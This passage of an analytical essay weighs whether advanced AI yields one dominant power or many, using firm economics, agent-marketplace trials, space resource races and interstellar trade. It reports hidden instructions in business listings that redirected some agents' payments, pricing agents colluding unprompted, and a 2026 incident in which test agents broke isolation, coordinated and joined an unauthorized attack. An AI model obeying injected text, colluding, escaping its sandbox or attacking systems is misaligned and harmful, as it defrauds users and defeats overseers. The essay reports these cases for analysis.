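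They argued that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so buyers choose cheaper models that are good enough. They also pointed to gaps in what a single model could do, since most models then failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so fewer jobs need a patchwork of services. The argument from cost still holds, but one company can sell both the expensive model and all the cheap ones, so a patchwork divides power only if different parties control the services.

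### What one AI would need to pull away

A leader four months ahead of its nearest rival has AI twice as capable if ability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Training a new model currently takes about three to six months, so a four-month lead leaves time for about one round of improvement before the rival begins the same round.

Self-improvement also seems to have diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in a model's errors requires doubling the training resources. But an AI that could learn new skills without retraining, as people do, might improve itself many times in the same four months. The leader would then have to turn its ability into power before rivals caught up. Winning elections or buying up competitors usually takes years, while sabotaging a rival's computers might take only days.

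A leader could also win slowly if bigger actors grow faster, as in Forethought's growth equation. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of the computer opponents usually keeps pulling away, because more land supports more cities, research and soldiers. Human opponents anticipate this and join forces against the leader, and long games often settle into two balanced alliances. But these players can talk instantly and care only about winning, whereas a leader could tempt real companies or states out of an alliance by offering good terms of trade. Two permanent alliances would also only just count as a multipolar world.

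### Why an economy has separate firms

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every service in a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and make sure the seller keeps to them. A firm avoids these costs by doing the work itself, but managing that work gets harder as the firm grows. The firm stops growing when managing one more activity would cost more than buying it from outside.

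Suppose each deal costs $10, and managing a firm's *n*th activity costs 10 cents times *n*. The firm will take on 100 activities, because managing another would cost more than a deal. If AI halves both costs, the firm will still take on 100. If AI cuts the cost of deals by 90% and the cost of management by half, the firm will shrink to 20 activities. If AI cuts the cost of deals by half and the cost of management by 90%, the firm will grow to 500. AI will probably reduce both costs a great deal, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls by the larger proportion.

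A Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), *Organizing Intelligence*, models the management side. It separates competence, meaning how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, meaning how well workers build on what their colleagues do. In its main example, a firm with *m* workers has an output per worker of

*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*k* − 1)

where *L* is the firm's competence and *k* its level of coordination. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. If *k* is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because workers spend more of their attention on one another. Output per worker is then highest when

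*m* = 1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1

| Coordination (*k*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker, compared with *k* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (typical people in the example) | 6 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Rises without limit |

The model's formula for a firm's best size does not include competence. An AI that became much better at every task but no better at coordination would therefore make firms more productive without making them larger. In this model, only better coordination endangers a plural economy.

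Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if AI coordination stays below the threshold, while one firm ends up with almost the whole market if coordination is above it. They suggest that AI could cross the threshold because copies of a model have the same weights, can share all their information about a task without loss and can work towards a single objective. Human colleagues forget things, misunderstand one another and have their own career interests.

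The threshold matters less if AI only just crosses it. At *k* = 1.1, dividing a very large firm's output equally between two firms would raise total costs by about 7%, and dividing it among ten would raise them by about 23%. A government could decide that keeping several firms was worth the extra cost, much as it might accept the cost of making its own chips. Imas and colleagues also say that regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm from emerging.

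Even the giant in their model has little power over anyone, because everyone can rent the same AI at the same price. If the giant tried to charge more than its costs, a newcomer could replace it. A real giant might own the best AI, the chips and the data centres, which a newcomer could not rent from anyone else. Whether concentrated production leads to concentrated power therefore depends on who controls these inputs, which the model leaves out.

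### Cheaper deals between strangers

AI could also reduce the costs of using a market. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a future in which personal agents search for good deals all day, negotiate with other people's agents and help enforce the agreements. Today, two people who could both gain from a deal may never meet, or may give up because a lawyer would cost more than the deal is worth.

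Agents might also be able to make promises that people cannot. If two agents could read each other's code, each could check in advance whether the other would cooperate in return, and cooperate only if it would. Encryption might let organizations train a shared model without revealing their data, so they would not have to merge to benefit from each other's information. The encryption this needs is still impractical for large AI systems.

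These tools would help small firms do together what only a large firm can do now, but they would also help cartels. Companies that want to keep prices high have always had trouble trusting one another, and a reliable way to check promises would remove that obstacle. If a group of firms all made binding promises to act together, they would be one actor, even if they kept separate names and owners.

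### Knowledge that cannot reach the centre

Coase's theory concerns the cost of organizing work. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for dividing control in 1945. He argued that a central planning board, which some economists then thought could run a whole economy, could never have the knowledge it needed. People on the spot have much of that knowledge, such as a shipper who knows which journeys are half empty, and it changes too fast to write down and send to the board. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have the knowledge, and that prices can coordinate those decisions.

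*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both parts of this case. AI can turn much of what people know from experience into data that a company can copy and send. It can also process far more of that data than any human manager can. Walmart's headquarters, for example, can now use sales records to learn details of local demand that once only a shopkeeper knew.

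Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three later share the profits according to how much each adds to every group they could have formed. A manager who owns a café could run it alone if the others made a poor offer, and so has a good reason to put effort into it. If headquarters owns both cafés, the managers lose that option, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés and make each manager's effort more valuable.

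Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. The rule for sharing profits gives a weight of 1/6 to what the manager adds in partnership with headquarters and 1/2 to what the manager adds alone. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

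λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager working alone could produce 20% of the value, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. Headquarters also works harder under central ownership, so centralization can be better even when the gain from coordination is smaller than that.

If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the condition no longer applies, and local ownership is always better in the model. This is Hayek's case. Even if the knowledge can travel, headquarters may be unable to use it all. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

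λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α of 20%, coordination would have to make effort 12 times as valuable if headquarters could follow only ten cafés, but just 1.2 times as valuable if AI let it follow all 100.

The model probably explains why chains have replaced many independent shops. In the 1980s the biscuit company Mrs. Fields used a computer at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% now. Other research finds that firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger.

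This evidence is about firms and industries, though, and does not show that one headquarters could run a whole economy. Even where four large competitors lead an industry, they still act separately. Mergers and cheap transport, among other things, also helped chains grow, so computers were not the only cause.

Hayek's argument also still applies in a new form. If every company has AI, each company will make more decisions, invent more products and react faster, which creates more for a planner to know. A planner's ability to process information would have to grow faster than the economy's ability to produce it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that signals take time to travel and that no contract can cover every situation, so some decisions would stay local even if AI made all of them.

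In their model, however, local managers have ownership mainly because it motivates them. An AI manager might work just as hard without owning anything, which would remove much of the case for local ownership.

### Copies that act as one

An organization can become very large if its members want the same thing. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition among brain emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For instance, a copy might accept deletion after finishing a job if other copies would carry on with its goals. Such a group would need to do little to monitor its members, and outsiders would find it hard to bribe them.

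Shulman thought superorganisms could be dangerous to human values but might also help solve global problems that require trust. His argument implies fewer and larger actors but does not by itself imply a singleton, because unrelated groups would still be rivals. One group could take over if the mind it was copied from was the best at nearly every job.

Today's models do not behave much like a superorganism. Users give their agents different tasks, and two copies of one model can argue opposite sides of a negotiation. Models would behave more like a superorganism if a developer trained them to put its own interests first, or if they came to share goals that nobody intended.

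### A sector that absorbs the others

Carvalho describes how power could become concentrated without unusual coordination among AIs. Governments want to win the race for AI, so they exempt AI companies from some rules, lend them money and protect them from spies. The companies can then raise money more cheaply than other firms and use it to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and the businesses that use their models. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole".

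The companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Once a firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its work around an AI model, the supplier can raise the price, up to a limit set by the alternatives. If its model saves the firm $10 million a year and the next best saves $8 million, the supplier can charge at most $2 million more than its rival, plus the firm's cost of switching. If the suppliers agree not to compete, they could take nearly all of the $10 million.

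Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. He wrote in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, and he accepted that cheap AI would make a black hole less likely. Rivals and open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so most customers have so far had alternatives. A government could reduce those alternatives by banning open models on security grounds, or by letting only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

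Even Carvalho's black hole scenario has two centres, the United States and China. Most other countries would lose much of their bargaining power, but there would be no singleton unless one of the two centres could dictate to the other.

### Trials with trading agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers and a colleague built to see how well agents trade. Each customer and each business had its own agent, and agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some runs and building contractors in others. A small market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

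A customer might want two dishes from a restaurant with parking. An order is worth twice the food's usual price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the food usually costs $20, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 when the order meets every requirement and loses $18 when the restaurant has no parking.

When a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still beat agents that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

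The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the quickest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A real market with this flaw would reward fast computers more than good food, and large companies can usually afford the fastest computers. The flaw may be temporary, since the trial used models from 2024 and 2025.

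Some businesses in the trial cheated by inventing awards and reviews, spreading rumours of food poisoning at other restaurants, or hiding text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to the cheating business. People with weaker agents would therefore lose money to people with stronger ones, at least until the weaker agents improved.

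Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues cite early studies in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, so a small advantage in each deal could add up.

Collusion is another risk. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which pricing agents built on GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Two separately owned companies using such agents might still act like a monopoly towards their customers.

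### Trials with agents that work together

Whether AI firms could grow without limit depends more on how well agents cooperate inside an organization. In the results that Imas and colleagues collected, they mostly do so poorly. In one set of tests, groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work. In another, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination among agents deserved less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs.

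An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale when nobody wants them to. Roughly 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them apart. They found a shared store of software, turned it into a message board and posted 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents had convinced one another of false ideas about how the testers were grading them, so they were not acting as an efficient superorganism. But the episode shows that agents given separate tasks may still act together. An economy that relies on agents to check and compete with one another would have to prevent this kind of contact, especially between copies of the same model.

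### What a short trial leaves out

In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents did not learn from earlier deals, and businesses could not reinvest their profits, buy competitors or go bankrupt. These processes would decide whether a market stayed divided. An agent that started level with its rivals, earned 2% more than they did in every round and reinvested the money would be only 10% larger than them after five rounds, but more than 50 times as large after 200.

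The agents also had to obey the rules of the market. They could not steal from a competitor, cut off its electricity or persuade a government to ban it. The trial could not show what happens in a rare crisis either. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, in which American share prices fell sharply within minutes. A market of agents could work well for years and then become much more concentrated after one such crash, if only the richest firms survived it.

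A better test would let agents reinvest, merge and replace one another over thousands of rounds, and compare markets with many owners to markets with few. It would still depend on the designers' assumptions about growth and law. Human markets have lasted for centuries partly because courts, competition laws and elections limit what the winners can do, and a simulation contains only the institutions its designers include.

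### Plural and still bad for people

A stable division of power among AIs would not necessarily be good for humans. In the main example used by Imas and colleagues, skilled workers earn 4.15 times the cost of running one copy of an AI before any AI arrives, 2.90 times once AI matches the average person, and 0.39 times once AI exceeds everyone at every task. AI firms have only about seven copies each throughout this decline, so people lose most of their wages even though the economy is full of small competitors. The product they make also gets cheaper, so their buying power falls less than these figures suggest.

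Humans in Hanson's em economy can hardly find work, but those who own land or shares can become rich because the economy grows so quickly. Their comfort depends on ems continuing to respect human property, and competition might weaken that respect over time. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles each month, while the other spends some of its income on helping humans and grows by 95% a month. After two years, the second firm will be only about half as large as the first and will have less of any influence that comes with size.

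Dividing power among AIs has advantages for people. If one AI has bad goals, the others may be able to contain it, and developers can learn from the failure before they build the next one. They might get no second attempt if a singleton had bad goals. But a singleton with good goals could forbid competition that puts generous agents at a disadvantage. It could also keep dangerous weapons away from everyone, which *Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts would be harder in a divided world.

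Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every person's agent an equal budget of a special currency, which agents could spend on shared resources such as computing time. They took the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division was fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else. But a more capable agent could still get more out of the same budget, and people without an agent would get nothing unless someone acted for them.

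## Reasoning about space and the end of technological progress

A technological lead cannot grow forever if there is a limited number of useful inventions to make. At technological maturity, when someone has found nearly all of them, the leader has little left to discover and its followers can catch up. Power would then depend mainly on who owned the energy and raw materials, most of which lie beyond Earth. No data exist on any of this, so the arguments rest on physics, economics and guesswork.

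### When discoveries run out

In the earlier growth example, economies of 60 and 40 grew ever faster, and the smaller stayed five years behind. Suppose they own similar resources and each can produce at most 6,000 at technological maturity. The larger economy reaches that limit after 9.9 years, when the smaller one produces only 118. The smaller one reaches it five years later, and the ratio of their outputs, which had risen from 1.5 to 51, falls to 1.

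Hoarding could lengthen the delay but not make it permanent, because followers can eventually make the same discoveries themselves. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have to use those five years to stop its followers from growing, or to take something they could not invent.

Technological maturity would also make any existing division of power harder to upset. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that new technology has often disrupted those in power, and that this would stop once there was nothing left to invent. That would help a balance between several powers to last as much as it would help a singleton.

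Once technological progress ends, differences in know-how would no longer give actors a reason to trade, just as they wouldn't if AIs copied one another's skills. Actors could still exchange energy collected near the Sun for metals from the asteroids, and they might also trade because they want different things. Suppose two actors each own 50 sites near the Sun and 50 far from it. One values a near site at 3 and a far site at 1, and the other does the reverse. Each starts with sites worth 200 to it, and if they swap the sites they value less, each ends up with sites worth 300.

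After that swap, however, neither needs anything more from the other, so the swap gives a strong actor no reason to keep the peace afterwards. A continuing exchange of energy for metals gives it one.

### Claiming the solar system first

Davidson's second argument in his essay for Forethought is that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. The largest of these is the Sun's energy, nearly all of which misses Earth. If the larger economy in the example claimed space resources in proportion to output when it was 51 times as large, it would get 98% of them. The smaller economy would still match its technology five years later, but would have only 2% of the resources to use it on.

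*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand from a regional power into an empire and still benefits from the land. But Russia, with the largest territory of any country, produces only a few per cent of world output, because technology and institutions have so far mattered more than land. Resources would matter much more if everyone had the same technology.

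Davidson left open whether claiming resources could also create dominance. If a country with 60% of world output takes 60% of the solar system, its share stays the same, and the others keep enough to resist it. If it takes over 90%, it has more than nine times as much as everyone else combined.

A head start could turn a modest lead in output into a much larger lead in resources. Suppose each side spends the same share of its output on machines that build more machines in space, and that these double at the same rate until all the resources are taken. If both sides start together, a side with 60% of the output gets 60% of the resources, or 1.5 times as much as the other. If that side starts early enough for its machines to double 2.6 times before the other begins, it gets about 9 times as much.

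The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* roughly estimates how fast a Dyson swarm could grow. The swarm would be a huge number of solar panels orbiting the Sun, and their power would help to mine asteroids for material to make more panels. The post estimates that the panels would cover 80 times their original area after four years, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months.

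| First mover's share of output | Head start at that pace | Share of resources claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60% |
| 60% | 20 months | 90% |
| 10% | 4 years | 90% |
| 90% | None | 90% |

The third row is the most surprising, because it would let a company or a middling state overtake the largest economy, provided the others did nothing for four years. A commenter on the post objected that rivals with the same technology would not wait even one year if they knew what a year was worth. The post suggests that a first mover could pass off its work as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Another commenter replied that the research needed would be larger than the Apollo programme and therefore hard to hide.

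Catching up might also be affordable at first. In the post's example, a rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A large state could raise that much money but might not have enough rockets. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* summarizes a study of military space planning, which also found that the advantage of investing first can be temporary because adversaries adapt.

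Davidson himself commented that growth on Earth might produce a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. Claiming the solar system would then matter mostly for making that advantage last.

### Law and interception

Current law would do little to prevent a race. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but it predates space mining and, as Global Security Review notes, leaves open who may use a mining site and how much they may extract. American law lets companies own what they mine, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* finds legal precedent for every step in building a Dyson swarm.

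Clearer rules could help even without a court to enforce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if an exclusive claim plainly broke international law. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open.

In a comment on the site LessWrong, Stone doubted that a weaker superpower could credibly threaten mutual destruction to get its share of other star systems, since it would be risking its own destruction over something that did it no immediate harm. But it would have milder options within the solar system, such as disabling robotic mining equipment without killing anyone, and it would have good reason to act before the equipment's owner grew strong enough to retaliate.

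The first mover might try to stop rivals from following it into space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether it could do so by filling low orbits with debris. If a rocket can expect *E* fatal collisions on its way through, its chance of surviving is

*P* = *e*^(−*E*)

At present *E* is about one in two million. If *E* were 10, only one rocket in 22,000 would get through. The note gives the mass needed to reach that level as 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized pellets, but its formula gives about 60,000 tonnes, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. The larger figure is about 30 times the payload that all the world's rockets carried in 2024.

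Both figures assume that every hit is fatal, but thin layers of shielding could keep hits from being fatal. Other countries could also attack the launch sites, which are hard to hide, or quickly send up craft to obstruct the first mover. Launching the debris from the Moon would take less energy, but the debris might take three to six months to settle into low orbits. An actor able to do this despite everyone's resistance could probably have dominated Earth directly.

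A bloc would also have to divide what it claimed. If the United States and its allies took 90% of the solar system and split it among themselves, each ally would have far more resources than the whole Earth has now, so power inside the bloc would stay divided.

### Trade between the stars

Within the solar system, messages take hours at most and goods take months or years. The nearest other star is 4.2 light-years from the Sun, so even a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years to reach it.

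Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, worked out what such delays would do to prices. He wrote the paper in 1978 and called its subject silly, but the economics is sound. A merchant who sends a cargo to another planet and waits for foreign goods in return has money tied up for two trips of *N* years each. The same money in bonds at an interest rate *r* would meanwhile have grown by a factor of

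(1 + *r*)^(2*N*)

Trade is therefore profitable only if the price of foreign goods relative to home goods is higher at home than abroad by at least that factor. The table shows the factor for three interest rates, ignoring the cost of the ship.

| One-way trip | *r* = 0.1% | *r* = 3% | *r* = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.01 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 42 years | 1.09 | 12 | 1.1 million |
| 100 years | 1.2 | 369 | Over 200 trillion |

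Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so a ten-year trip at 99% of the speed of light takes only 17 months for those on board. Krugman showed that this doesn't reduce the interest, because a bond the merchant could have bought instead would have matured by the clocks at home.

Interest rates tend to be high when an economy grows fast, so trade in goods between stars would be hopeless during an AI boom. It might become more practical at technological maturity if growth and interest rates both fell close to zero, but the energy would still be expensive. Getting one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes 125 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $6 million at five cents each, and the ship also has to slow down. Few goods would be worth shipping when a message could carry instructions for making them.

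Hickman (2018), in *Potential Issues for Interplanetary and Interstellar Trade*, therefore expected nearly all such trade to be in intangible goods. He warned that the distances would make it hard to share a currency or collect debts from governments. Marginal Revolution's *How easy would it be to trade with aliens?* (2008) mentions entertainment and scientific information as possible exports, and raises the problem of enforcing a copyright 20 light-years away.

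Two civilizations might trade information without courts if each kept sending it only as long as the other did. If they were 20 light-years apart and one stopped sending, the other would notice after 20 years, and what it had already sent would keep arriving for another 20. The cheater would therefore get 40 years of information for free. At 3% interest, honesty is more profitable than cheating only if sending the information costs less than 31% of what the information received is worth (1 divided by 1.03^40). That condition should be easy to meet, because copying information costs almost nothing. But at technological maturity neither side would have any useful inventions left to send, so they could exchange only things like art, news and descriptions of places the other had not seen.

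Trade between stars would give neither side much reason to avoid war. A colony around another star has to make nearly everything it uses, so by the autarky formula it would lose almost nothing if trade stopped. Hanson's doubts about self-sufficient colonies apply to early settlements near Earth, which could still buy what they lacked.

### Attack across great distances

Distance might also keep the peace by making attacks difficult. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, summarizes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two technologically mature civilizations, each occupying a whole galaxy. A laser beam arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information that is millions of years old, so the beam would miss anything that moved unpredictably. A fast projectile can steer towards its target, but the defender can see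 it coming and needs little energy to push it off course. An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it visible for thousands of years.

This case for defence is much weaker between neighbouring stars. A projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would give a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away more than 250,000 years of warning. A colony 20 light-years away would have about two years, or ten weeks if the projectile travelled at 99%. Planets and Dyson swarms are also easy targets, because their positions are predictable. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a defender with a Dyson swarm needs only a fifth of the attacker's energy, but expects attackers to have the advantage in the first 20 years or so after settlers arrive.

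If defenders do have the advantage over attackers, the first settlers of a star could keep it indefinitely. That could preserve independent powers, or it could protect a single actor that had claimed every star first. Even an agreed way of dividing the stars might not keep power divided. In an auction, for instance, the richest bidder could buy most of them.

### Whether a singleton could hold its colonies

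A government on Earth could not run a colony 100 light-years away by giving orders, since it would wait 200 years for each reply. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* therefore describes a central authority over the galaxy as extremely unlikely and predicts that values will drift apart.

Forethought describes how a ruler could get around the delay by sending its goals along with the settlers. Each probe would carry an AI with those goals and build a radio telescope to receive later instructions. The colony would keep several copies of the original AI, and could restart one to check whether its successors still had the same goals. Such colonies might act together without consulting one another, much as the clans of copies in Hanson's em economy do.

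Storing the AI's program without errors is easier than keeping its goals stable. The AI would have to learn and make decisions in situations its designers never imagined, and nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals would survive thousands of years of this. Small risks also add up across many colonies. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of changing its goals in any year, one would do so every 1,000 years on average. The chance that all of them kept their original goals for 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

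What one disloyal colony could do depends on whether it can defend itself.

| | Goals stay fixed | Goals drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Whoever settles first keeps control, whether that is one actor or many | Colonies break away, and the centre cannot retake them |
| **Attack is easier** | The strongest actor can conquer the rest and keep what it takes | Colonies rebel and their neighbours try to crush them, so no arrangement is secure |

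Only the left-hand column allows a singleton to last across many stars. Bostrom's definition also requires it to act as a single agency. Colonies that merely shared goals might still disagree about how to pursue them, and with no quick way to settle the disagreement, they could become rivals.

The faster the first probe travels, the more its head start matters. Suppose a leader's probe travels at half the speed of light and takes 40 years to reach a star 20 light-years away. A follower that launches 15 years later at 90% of the speed of light arrives almost three years earlier. But if the leader's probe travels at 99%, a follower has to launch within about ten weeks to have any chance of arriving first, because nothing can go faster than light. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes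 to that speed, enough to send one to every galaxy within reach. Small probes are the easiest to launch that fast but the hardest to slow down on arrival, and they have to stop to claim anything.
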